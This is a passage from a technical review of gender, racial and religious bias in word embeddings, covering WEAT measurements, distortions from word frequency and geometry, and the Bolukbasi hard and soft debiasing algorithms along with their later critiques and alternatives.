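*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) describes a similar test with much longer lists of emotional words, taken from a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse text. European American names were again more strongly associated with pleasant words, but male and female names showed no clear difference. This suggests that racial bias in these vectors is mainly a matter of positive and negative associations, while gender bias concerns roles. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) supports this,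 since it found less clear racial associations with occupations than with positive and negative words. The 2016 study looked for racial bias almost entirely in occupations, so it would have missed much of what WEAT detects.

A researcher also has to think of a bias before testing for it. An American might never think to check Indian surnames for associations with caste. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) therefore presents an algorithm that groups names and searches for the words that set each group apart. In three public embeddings, the algorithm found racial, gender, religious and age associations, among others, and crowd workers confirmed that most were consistent with human stereotypes.

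### How closely the vectors follow the labour market

Caliskan and colleagues also compared their vectors with employment and census data. They scored 50 occupations by their association with female and male words, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They did the same with 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Tracy, and the correlation with census figures was 0.84. It is not a stereotype that most people named Tracy are women, but the procedure that learns this from text also learns that nurses are women, and it does not distinguish harmless regularities from harmful ones.

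The fit is looser in Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They average the vectors for a group's words into one vector, $v_1$ for the first group and $v_2$ for the second, and measure how much nearer a list *M* of neutral words is to one than to the other:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{w\in M}\bigl(\|w-v_1\|-\|w-v_2\|\bigr)$$

In the Google News vectors, the share of women in an occupation explained 46% of the variation in its gender score, compared with 81% in the other study, which found a correlation of 0.90. Both figures show a strong relationship, but neither is a definitive measure of how closely vectors reflect employment, because the studies used different vectors, occupations and formulas, and Garg and colleagues put the share of women on a logarithmic scale.

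The line that Garg and colleagues fitted passes through zero, so the vectors for occupations with equal numbers of men and women show no measurable lean toward either gender on average. The researchers conclude that the vectors match the size of the gender gap as well as its direction. But distance between vectors has no natural unit, so the fitted line determines how many percentage points a given distance stands for. This comparison therefore can't show whether the vectors exaggerate the gender gap in the workforce.

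They then tested whether the vectors' gender associations more closely match the share of women in each occupation or stereotypes about it. To measure stereotypes, they used the crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had given them. For the same occupations, the ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in the vectors' gender associations, and employment alone explained 41%. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings remained strongly significant. Occupations rated as more female than their employment figures would predict also tended to have vectors that were more female than those figures would predict, with a correlation of 0.65.

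This is good evidence that the vectors contain more than employment statistics. It is weaker evidence that employment has no influence of its own, because a regression tends to give more weight to whichever variable is measured with less error. The crowd rated the words themselves, whereas someone had to match the census's employment categories to single words by hand. The employment figures are also for 2015, while the news articles cover other years too.

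### A hundred years of books

Garg and colleagues also used nine sets of word vectors, one for each decade, trained on books and other American texts from the twentieth century. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, a given gender score corresponded to about the same share of women in an occupation. The average occupation was more closely associated with men throughout, but this association progressively weakened from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more occupations.

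*Intelligent*, *logical* and similar adjectives also became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives most associated with women were *charming*, *placid* and *delicate* in 1910 and *maternal*, *morbid* and *artificial* in 1990, which does not look like simple progress. Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on individual words. *Hysterical* fell from the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 to below the top 100 in 1990, yet in the Google News vectors it is more associated with women than *emotional* is.

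For ethnic groups, they used 20 surnames each. In the Google News vectors, these occupations were the five closest to each group:

| Surnames | Closest occupations |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | housekeeper, mason, artist, janitor, dancer |
| Asian | professor, official, secretary, conductor, physicist |
| White | smith, blacksmith, surveyor, sheriff, weaver |

*Smith* appears because it is a surname. Many of the others are recognisable stereotypes. The scores also correlated with census data on who does which job, clearly for Hispanic workers (*p* < 10⁻⁵) and less clearly for Asian workers (*p* < 0.05).

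In the paper's historical results, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames in 1910, compared with White surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous*, *hateful* and *cruel*. By 1990 they included *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive*. The adjectives changed most in the 1960s, when the 1965 Immigration and Nationality Act brought a steep rise in Asian immigration, and in the 1980s, when more of those immigrants' children were growing up. In *New York Times* articles, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the association strengthened after the World Trade Center attacks of 1993 and 2001.

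Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of the study because Black and White Americans share so many surnames that the selection procedure produced almost the same list for both. First names would separate the groups better, which is why WEAT uses them, but they introduce a problem with word frequency.

### The documents behind a score

Correlations with the census don't identify the sentences that put science nearer to men. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced the association back to individual documents. They define a document's contribution as the change in the score *B* when it is missing from the training text:

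$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where *w* stands for the vectors learned from everything and $\tilde w$ for those learned without document *p*. Retraining once for every article would take far too long. Brunet and colleagues instead train GloVe once, subtract one document's word counts from the full table and estimate how far each word on the WEAT lists would move. The estimate uses the slope and curvature of the function that GloVe minimises, and treats all other parameters as fixed. This gives a new set of approximate vectors, from which they recalculate the WEAT score.

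They tried it on 20 years of the *New York Times*, where the effect size for science and arts was 1.14, and on Simple English Wikipedia, where it was 0.96. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly (*r*² of at least 0.985). Removing random documents made a significant difference in 2 of 36 cases, while removing documents selected by the method did so in 38 of 40.

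Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the newspaper corpus, reduced the effect size of the association in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had picked the articles using GloVe. In the GloVe vectors, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Neither removal noticeably affected performance on analogies.

Most of the articles that strengthened the association were about male scientists and engineers, including an obituary of an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men. An accurate obituary isn't prejudiced, but it can still strengthen the association, which comes from who became a scientist, whom the Academy elected and whose death the newspaper chose to report, as well as from anything writers said about women. One of the articles that most weakened it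 was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition. The article had this effect because it mentioned women and astronomy in the same sentences, and GloVe counts how often words appear near each other, regardless of what the sentences say about them.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the test's lists, only related words. Word vectors reflect such indirect links, so searching a corpus for sentences with *she* and *physics* would miss part of the cause. Removing the ten Wikipedia documents chosen by Brunet and colleagues' method lowered the score by 40%, compared with 4% for ten chosen by a simpler method based on word counts.

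Removing a few articles, 0.07% of the *New York Times*, can neutralise the WEAT score and still leave most of the stereotyped text in place. Many of these articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words on their lists. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, and WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 3.7 million uses of *her* in Wikipedia and 5,706 of *hers*, yet each makes up one eighth of the usual list of female words. Someone could exploit this sensitivity to rare words to make an embedding pass the test.

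### Which words go on the lists

The choice of words also matters when the words are common. When Zhang and colleagues scored occupations with one gendered word pair and then another, the score changed by more than one standard deviation in 69% of cases. Even capitalization made a difference, as the directions from *gal–guy* and *Gal–Guy* had a similarity of 0.03, barely better than chance. Neutral, clearly opposite pairs such as *she–he* worked best.

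Zhang and colleagues used one word on each side, while WEAT typically uses eight. Averaging over several words reduces noise that is particular to one word, but it doesn't help if the whole list is poorly chosen. Some researchers now use resampling to check how much their results depend on the choice of words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) recalculates WEAT-style scores for each year of a historical corpus using random draws from its word lists. If a conclusion depends on two or three words, the recalculated scores will vary widely.

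Lists of names need more care, because many names are common in several groups. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started from more than 136,000 American first names, with estimates of how often each belongs to people of each race. It used both these estimates and an embedding model to find the names most distinctive of each group, and ended up with 200 names for five groups. This method is sensible for testing how another program treats names, but it would be partly circular for a WEAT, because embeddings would have helped select the words used to test for associations in embeddings.

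### Rare names and unpleasant words

Word frequency is a more serious problem, because longer lists don't average it away. Valentini and colleagues scored every word in a GloVe embedding by its closeness to female and male words. Roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. To test whether this was because common words appear in more male contexts, the researchers shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia at random and trained new vectors on the result. Common words still leaned male, even though shuffling removes stereotypes from the text by giving every word random neighbours.

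The likely reason is that *he* is much more common than *she*, with 11.8 million uses in Wikipedia against 3.5 million, and that vectors encode how common a word is as well as what it means. Valentini and colleagues suggest going back to counts, using essentially the ratio that Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated for *man* and *woman* but with whole lists of male and female words. This score had no clear relationship with frequency in either shuffled or unshuffled text, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It is noisy for rare words and misses the indirect links that Brunet and colleagues found important.

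How much word frequency distorts a WEAT depends on the target lists. If the mathematics words and the arts words are about equally common, frequency shifts both averages by a similar amount, and the shift cancels when the test subtracts one from the other. It doesn't cancel if one list is much rarer, which is an obvious concern with lists of European American and African American names.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, show what can go wrong. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and made a separate set of word2vec vectors for each area, by training one model on a shared sample and then continuing with 500,000 local tweets. On each set they ran the WEAT for names and pleasantness, using the words from Caliskan and colleagues. They then compared the scores with surveys,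 IAT results and residential segregation in the same areas. The table gives the strength of each relationship in standardised units, with asterisks for the statistically significant ones:

| Local measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
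| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

None of the five relationships was significant once van Loon and colleagues accounted for how often Black names appeared among all the names. With only the standard controls, which include poverty, education and population density, the first two rows, taken alone, would suggest that local language reveals local prejudice. The other three rows show the opposite pattern, in which areas whose scores were more anti-Black had *less* racial resentment.

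One proposed explanation is that word vectors place rare words near each other, and people use negative words less often than positive ones. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, regardless of what people tweet about those who have it. Black names are rarest where few Black people live, so those areas get the most anti-Black scores.

Van Loon and colleagues make a persuasive case, though it is not quite as complete as they suggest. The figure for segregation is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency, although it is significant only with the standard controls. Name frequency therefore explains it away no better than poverty and education did. And if attitudes vary with the share of Black residents, controlling for name frequency removes some real differences along with the false ones. The data do support their narrower claim that the WEAT scores add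 no significant information beyond name frequency.

### Faults in the geometry

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, but in many models they don't. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, two randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine of 0.997, so nearly all vectors look alike and a WEAT has to rely on tiny differences. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this by centring the vectors at zero and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after the correction. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance, and effect sizes rose in some tests and fell in others.

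The corrected scores aren't necessarily the true ones. The rescaling also enlarges directions in which the vectors barely vary, and some of these may be noise, although it improved scores on ordinary tests of word similarity for the most uneven models. Still, because the correction can change the scores, a single significant WEAT result on a contextual model is weak evidence of bias.

WEAT and the gender direction also measure different things. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that direct bias in three static embeddings lies almost entirely along one direction, while the associations WEAT measures are spread over many. An embedding can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

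Newer models still show these associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports WEAT results for two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, on artificial job advertisements. Some advertisements used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition and independence, and others used "communal" language, which stresses care and cooperation. The agentic advertisements were closer to male words than the communal ones were, with effect sizes (*d*) from 1.01 to 1.45. Because *d* ignores scale, these values show that the models separate the two kinds of advertisement consistently, but the difference between them could still be small.

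### Biased vectors or biased writers

If a test is meant to measure whether a set of vectors represents two groups of names differently, a difference caused by word frequency still counts. Caliskan and colleagues imagine a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's vector is. It would give a lower rating to a review that mentions actors with African American names, whether those names are near unpleasant words because of what people wrote or only because the names are rare. The racial result therefore holds as a finding about the vectors, at least for the static embeddings in which several groups have found it.

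The result is much less secure as a finding about the people who wrote the text. None of the confirmations with longer word lists or crowd workers rules out name frequency as the explanation. Van Loon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, in which bias scores for minority names closely followed how often the names appeared. A convincing test of attitudes would need names matched for frequency, or vectors that don't encode frequency.

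The link between gender and occupations is better supported. It appears in both word2vec and GloVe when measured with several formulas, and it correlates with employment figures and human ratings across dozens of jobs. Word frequency alone is unlikely to explain why so many occupations fall in the right order. *Nurse* also leans female in plain word counts on Wikipedia.

Comparisons between places and periods are the least reliable, because names and pronouns change in frequency from one corpus to the next. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* reports WEAT-style scores for 82 languages on Wikipedia and 75 on the wider web, with stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The study used word lists translated from English, and a translated word may be common in one language and rare in another. The analysis of Asian surnames over time has a similar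 weakness. These surnames presumably became more common in print as the Asian population of the United States grew, and by the mechanism van Loon and colleagues describe, that alone would have moved them away from words like *monstrous*. American attitudes towards Asian immigrants did change over the century, but the vectors can't show how much of the movement is due to that.

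## How the 2016 debiasing algorithm works

The bluntest way to deal with a gender direction is to delete it from every word. Ben Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, a blog post for researchers in the digital humanities, did this the year before Bolukbasi and colleagues published their method. Schmidt had trained word2vec vectors on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. To remove a direction *u* of length one, he replaced each vector *w* with

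$$w'=w-(w\cdot u)\,u$$

The dot product gives how far *w* extends along *u*, and the subtraction removes that part. Schmidt first tried this on an ambiguous word, *bank*. After he removed *cashier*, *depositors* and *check* from it, the nearest other word was *river*. He then removed the differences between *he* and *she* and between *man* and *woman* from every word in the reviews.

Before the change, the words nearest to *she* included *lady*, *bubbly* and *ditzy*. Afterwards *he* was the nearest, and *guy* had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. *Professor* had also replaced *teacher* in the list, presumably because students more readily use the grander title for men. The method works well for studying how students write, which was Schmidt's aim. It found 377 pairs of words that seem to be used in the same way for different genders, including *genius* and *goddess*.

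Subtracting the difference between *he* and *she* would be a poor repair, however, because it leaves the two words with identical vectors, so a program could no longer tell them apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who worked independently of Schmidt, wanted *receptionist* to lose its female association and *queen* to keep hers. Their main algorithm, hard debiasing, therefore treats neutral and gendered words differently.

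### Choosing what to remove, and from which words

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction *g*, which the researchers had computed from ten pairs such as *she* and *he*. They wrote the algorithm more generally, so that it could also handle a bias that needs several directions. It takes defining sets $D_1,\dots,D_n$, each containing words that differ mainly in the property in question, and measures how the words in each set vary around their average $\mu_i$:

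$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}$$

The *k* directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that account for most of this variation span the bias subspace *B*. The part of any vector that lies in the subspace is

$$w_B=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues used *k* = 1, which makes *B* the line along *g*.

The algorithm also needs a list of the words that should be neutral. There are far fewer gendered words than neutral ones, so the researchers listed the gendered words and treated everything else as neutral. They searched the dictionary definitions of their 26,377 words for terms such as *female*, *man* and *daughter*, then checked the results by hand, because a neutral word such as *mating* can have a definition that mentions a female. When in doubt, they called a word neutral, as they did with all clothing, because people of any gender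 might wear it. That left 218 gendered words. Most are obvious, but the list also includes *lion*, *deer*, *barbershop*, *diva* and *feminism*, and the researchers say users should adapt it to their own application.

To cover the rest of the three million entries, the researchers used the hand-made list to train a linear classifier, a program that looks for a flat boundary between two groups of vectors. This brought the total to 6,449 gendered words. The classifier's accuracy was well over 99%, but labeling every word neutral would be 99.2% accurate, because only 0.8% of the training words are gendered. With the two classes weighted equally, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are truly gendered with the share of gendered words that the classifier flags, was only 0.63. If the two shares were equal, each would be about 63%, so the longer list probably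 contains many mistakes.

*Demo*, a walkthrough for the bias-measuring software library Responsibly, shows one such mistake. In its rerun of the algorithm on the full Google News vectors, the classifier labelled *teenager* as gendered, so the word kept its gender component, while *serviceman* lost its component entirely.

### Neutralise, then equalise

The neutralising step is Schmidt's subtraction, applied only to the neutral words. The algorithm then stretches what is left back to length one:

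$$w\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w-w_B}{\|w-w_B\|}$$

A small invented example has three numbers per word, with gender as the first number and female as positive:

- *nurse* = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- *woman* = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- *man* = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

All three vectors have length one. *Nurse* has a similarity of 0.768 to *woman* and 0.024 to *man*. Neutralising sets the first number in *nurse*'s vector to zero, which leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), a vector of length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6).

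*Nurse* now has no gender component, but its similarity is still 0.36 to *woman* and 0.48 to *man*, because *woman* and *man* also differ in their third number. Real pairs have such differences too. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, by more than other gendered pairs would suggest, so removing *g* from *babysit* would not make it equally close to both.

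The equalising step deals with this. It takes sets of words that should differ only in gender, such as *woman* and *man*. For each set *E*, it finds the average vector $\mu$ and removes the gender part of that average:

$$\nu=\mu-\mu_B$$

It then rebuilds every word in the set from this shared part and a gender part:

$$w\ \leftarrow\ \nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\|w_B-\mu_B\|}$$

In the example, the average of *woman* and *man* is (0.1, 0, 0.7), so $\nu$ is (0, 0, 0.7). The square root is √0.51, or 0.714, and the fraction is +1 on the gender axis for *woman* and −1 for *man*, so *woman* becomes (0.714, 0, 0.7) and *man* becomes (−0.714, 0, 0.7).

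| | *nurse* and *woman* | *nurse* and *man* |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.768 | 0.024 |
| After neutralising | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| After equalising | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Any neutral word ends up equally close to both words in any equalised pair. The two words in the pair now differ only along *g*, and the neutral word has no component along *g*, so its dot product with each of them is the same. For example, *babysit* ends up equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*, though it can still be closer to both of them than to *gal* and *guy*.

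The method would fail if it didn't subtract $\mu_B$. In Responsibly's figures for the real vectors, *female* has a gender component of +0.283 and *male* has one of +0.084, so *male* also leans slightly female. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that phrases such as *male nurse* cause this. If the algorithm only rescaled these components, both would stay positive and the two words would have the same vector. With the subtraction, the components of *male* and *female* become −0.337 and +0.337.

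Equalising leaves the two words in a pair about as far apart as they were, but makes gender the only difference between them. *King* and *queen* differ in many ways in news text, and averaging discards the differences unrelated to gender. The formula then restores the lost length along *g*, which moves the gender component of *king* from −0.147 to −0.430. *Monastery*, which had almost no gender component, goes from 0.008 to −0.418. The algorithm is meant to reduce gender in some words, but this step greatly increases it in others, although a user might accept that for words that are gendered by definition.

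### The softer version

Some of the discarded differences are useful. A program that predicts the next word should know, for example, that *grandfather* can be a verb and *grandmother* can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer soft debiasing, which changes the geometry as little as possible. It looks for one matrix *T* that transforms every word vector, and chooses the *T* that minimises

$$\|(TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^{\top}(TB)\|_F^2$$

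Here *W* contains all the word vectors as columns and *N* only the neutral ones. The *F* means squaring all the entries of a matrix and adding them up. The first term measures the total change in the dot products between words, so it penalises any loss of the original similarities. The second measures the gender component that remains in the neutral words. The parameter λ sets how much change in the similarities to accept for a given reduction in the gender component. When λ is zero, the best choice is to leave the vectors unchanged, and as λ grows, the gender component of the neutral words shrinks towards zero. The researchers used λ = 0.2.

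"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" states that a large λ has exactly the same effect as neutralising. That is true of the neutral words, but *T* also applies to the gendered words. Because thousands of neutral words point in all 300 dimensions, *T* can bring the second term to zero only by removing the gender direction entirely, including from *mother* and *father*. At that extreme, soft debiasing is close to what Schmidt did.

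### What the tests found

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran their analogy generator again on the debiased vectors and hired crowd workers to judge the new pairs. By their count, the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6% with hard debiasing, and by less with soft debiasing. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. For example, the generator still paired *ovarian cancer* with *prostate cancer*.

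The 6% figure depends on the same ambiguity about votes as the 19% figure. In the printed ratings for hard debiasing, nine pairs have at least six stereotype votes, which gives 6%, and 13 have at least five. Under the paper's stated five-vote rule, the share of pairs rated as stereotypes falls from 25% to 9%, which is still a large drop.

A bigger problem is that the result was close to inevitable, because the generator looks for pairs that differ in the same direction as *she* and *he*. After equalising, *she* and *he* differ only along *g*, and no neutral word has any component along *g*, so a pair of neutral words always scores zero. *Nurse* and *surgeon* could not have appeared on the new list whatever else the vectors contained. All 13 pairs with five or more votes include a word from the list of 218, such as *hostess* (paired with *bartender*) or *ballerina* (paired with *dancer*).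 In Responsibly's rerun, the generator ran out of real candidates before finding 150 pairs. The last thirty, which included *April* and *June*, scored about 0.00000003.

The paper's best-known example of success is the puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to ?". The original vectors give *nurse* and the hard-debiased ones give *physician*. The restriction that Nissim and colleagues criticise rules out *doctor*, so *physician* is about as good an answer as the solver could give. But this answer also follows from the arithmetic, because hard debiasing sets the lean towards *she* to zero for every neutral word. Among those words, the solver just looks for the nearest neighbour of *doctor*.

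The researchers also checked that the vectors were still useful. RG and WS are lists of word pairs whose similarity people have rated, and the third test is a standard set of analogies. Higher scores are better:

| | RG | WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Scores on the full set of three million entries also barely changed, and Responsibly's results on several other benchmarks were the same. This is good for anyone who wants to use the vectors, but it also shows how little debiasing changes them. Occupations had an average cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, and removing a component of that size turns a vector by less than five degrees.

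Indirect bias was harder to check, because the measure β works by removing a word's gender component, and neutral words no longer have one. Bolukbasi and colleagues give only one example. They again ranked occupations along the line from *softball* to *football*, and found that *infielder* and *major leaguer* had replaced *receptionist* and *waitress* in the top five on the softball side. *Bookkeeper* was still in the top five, in fourth place. In Responsibly's figures, its lean towards *softball* fell from 0.179 to 0.104 after debiasing. Nothing about bookkeeping explains the remaining 0.104, which may be noise or gender information that the algorithm missed.

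The paper's abstract nonetheless ends by claiming that "the resulting embeddings can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias." None of the experiments put the debiased vectors into an application and measured how it treated men and women. They show that neutral words no longer have a component along *g*, which is a much narrower finding. Later researchers devised tests of the remaining geometry, and hard debiasing failed them.

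### Confining gender to one number

Some of the weaknesses come from repairing vectors after training. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, object that hard debiasing depends on a classifier, whose mistakes carry over into the vectors. They also object that it permanently deletes information that matters in fields such as medicine. Their alternative, gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), trains new vectors in which one number is reserved for gender:

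$$w=[\,w^{(a)};\,w^{(g)}\,]$$

The last number, $w^{(g)}$, should hold the gender information, and the rest of the vector, $w^{(a)}$, should be free of it. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is GloVe's ordinary error, which measures how badly the vectors reproduce the word counts. The other two are

$$J_D=-\Bigl|\sum_{w\in M}w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in F}w^{(g)}\Bigr|,\qquad J_E=\sum_{w\in N}\bigl(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\bigr)^2$$

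where *M*, *F* and *N* are the male, female and neutral words. Making $J_D$ small pushes the reserved numbers of male and female words apart, within fixed limits. $J_E$ penalises neutral words for any lean in the rest of the vector along $v_g$, the average difference there between male words and their female counterparts. The program recalculates $v_g$ at the start of each pass through the data.

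Sun and colleagues note that users can keep the gender number or drop it. They have to drop it to remove the stereotypes, because *doctor* and *housekeeper* still lean in opposite directions in that number. Although the method has no classifier, it still depends on word lists. Zhao and colleagues use dictionary definitions to sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words, and a wrong entry would affect training too.

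Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on Wikipedia and applied hard debiasing, the older method, to a copy of the GloVe vectors. The average gender component of occupations was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing, so hard debiasing removed more by this measure. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing words gendered by definition from stereotypes. In each of 440 questions, the researchers checked which of four word pairs was most like *he* and *she*. One pair was gendered by definition (*waiter* and *waitress*), one was a stereotype (*doctor* and *nurse*), and two were unrelated to gender (*dog* and *cat*, *cup* and *lid*).

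| | Definition chosen, all 440 | Stereotype chosen, all 440 | Definition chosen, 40 with new pairs | Stereotype chosen, 40 with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 6.4% | 25% | 27.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75% | 15% |

The 97.7% is inflated because training had already pushed apart 20 of the 22 definitional pairs. The right-hand columns cover the two pairs not used in training, so they are a fairer test, but they contain only 40 questions, and a score of 75% means 30 correct answers. Hard debiasing got 25% right, no better than choosing at random from four options. It may have wrongly neutralised the words in those two pairs, which would support the complaint about classifier mistakes, but Zhao and colleagues don't examine the cause.

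On the usual benchmarks, GN-GloVe scored slightly higher than GloVe on most similarity tests and about two points lower on analogies. Its main practical drawback is that it requires retraining. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon* (2020) points out that GN-GloVe cannot repair existing vectors, such as the Google News set, and many users never see the text behind the vectors they download.

### From gender to race and religion

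These methods treat gender as a line with two ends, but race and religion have more than two groups, so they don't fit on a single line. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard and soft debiasing to handle more than two groups. (The reversed query behind their title doesn't affect the debiasing method.) Each defining set has one word for every group, and the researchers find the main directions in which the words vary around their set's average. The 2016 formulas already allowed for larger sets and several directions, so most of the new work was choosing the words and measuring the result.

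They trained word2vec vectors on about 56 million sentences that Americans had posted on Reddit, and took stereotypes from earlier studies of how Americans see each group. To measure bias, they averaged the cosine distance between words for the groups, *T*, and words from *N* lists of stereotyped attributes:

$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,N}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr)$$

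They treat a score closer to 1 as less biased, because a distance of 1 means that two vectors are at right angles.

| | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Every score moved towards 1, and every change was statistically significant, although the change from hard debiasing for race was only narrowly so (*p* = 0.03). Soft debiasing moved the gender and race scores further than hard debiasing did, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the reverse with their analogies.

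However, the measure has a serious flaw, because it averages over all the groups and can hide the differences between them that make up a stereotype. Suppose a word for one group has a cosine of 0.2 with *criminal* and a word for another has −0.2. Their distances are 0.8 and 1.2, which average to a perfect score of 1 even though the embedding treats the two groups differently. If both words had a cosine of 0.1, the embedding would treat the groups alike but get a worse score of 0.9. The table therefore shows that words for the groups moved away from the stereotyped words on average, but not whether the gaps between groups closed.

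In a more direct check, Manzini and colleagues also counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards a given religion, and compared the count with the profession's own lean before debiasing. Removing three directions eliminated the professions' components along them, but the professions largely kept the same neighbours. The correlation fell from 0.86 in the original vectors to 0.71 after debiasing for *muslim*, from 0.93 to 0.83 for *christian*, and from 0.77 to 0.74 for *jew*.

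Debiasing had small, mixed effects on ordinary language tasks. Programs got slightly better at recognising names and splitting sentences into phrases, but usually got worse at labelling parts of speech, by up to 3.5 percentage points after debiasing for religion. The researchers caution that many of these changes may not be significant and that word lists drawn from American studies may not suit other countries.

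### When every noun has a gender

All these methods rely on most words being neutral. Spanish has no neutral word for a nurse, only *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man. If hard debiasing neutralised these words, it would remove information that the grammar requires, but if it listed them as gendered, the neutralising step would skip them and leave any stereotype in place. Even *agua* (water) is feminine, and it appears alongside feminine adjectives that also describe women. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammar influences the vectors more than stereotyped subject matter does. Reducing every word in the text to its dictionary form may weaken both influences.

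Bolukbasi and colleagues left such languages for future work. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, took them up by separating two directions. They found a semantic direction from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* (woman and man), much as in English, and a grammatical direction $d_g$ from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The two overlap, with a cosine of 0.389, so the researchers subtracted the grammatical part from the semantic direction *d*:

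$$d_s=d-(d\cdot d_g)\,d_g$$

Most Spanish words for objects lie near zero along $d_s$, as they should. Feminine forms of occupations lie further from zero than masculine forms, so the embedding represents men as closer to the default. In an embedding that puts Spanish and English in one space, *abogado* (male lawyer) is also closer to the English word *lawyer* than *abogada* (female lawyer) is.

Zhou and colleagues used a remedy that resembles equalising. They removed the $d_s$ component from words for objects and shifted the two forms of each occupation until they were equally far from zero. The gap between how strongly masculine forms associate with male words and feminine forms with female words fell from 3.69 to 0.31 across 58 Spanish occupations, and from 2.34 to 0.24 across 23 French ones. Word similarity scores hardly changed. Hard-debiasing English vectors and then aligning the Spanish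 ones to them reduced the Spanish gap only to 3.57. As with the 2016 analogies, the successful method directly adjusts something very close to what the test measures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain.

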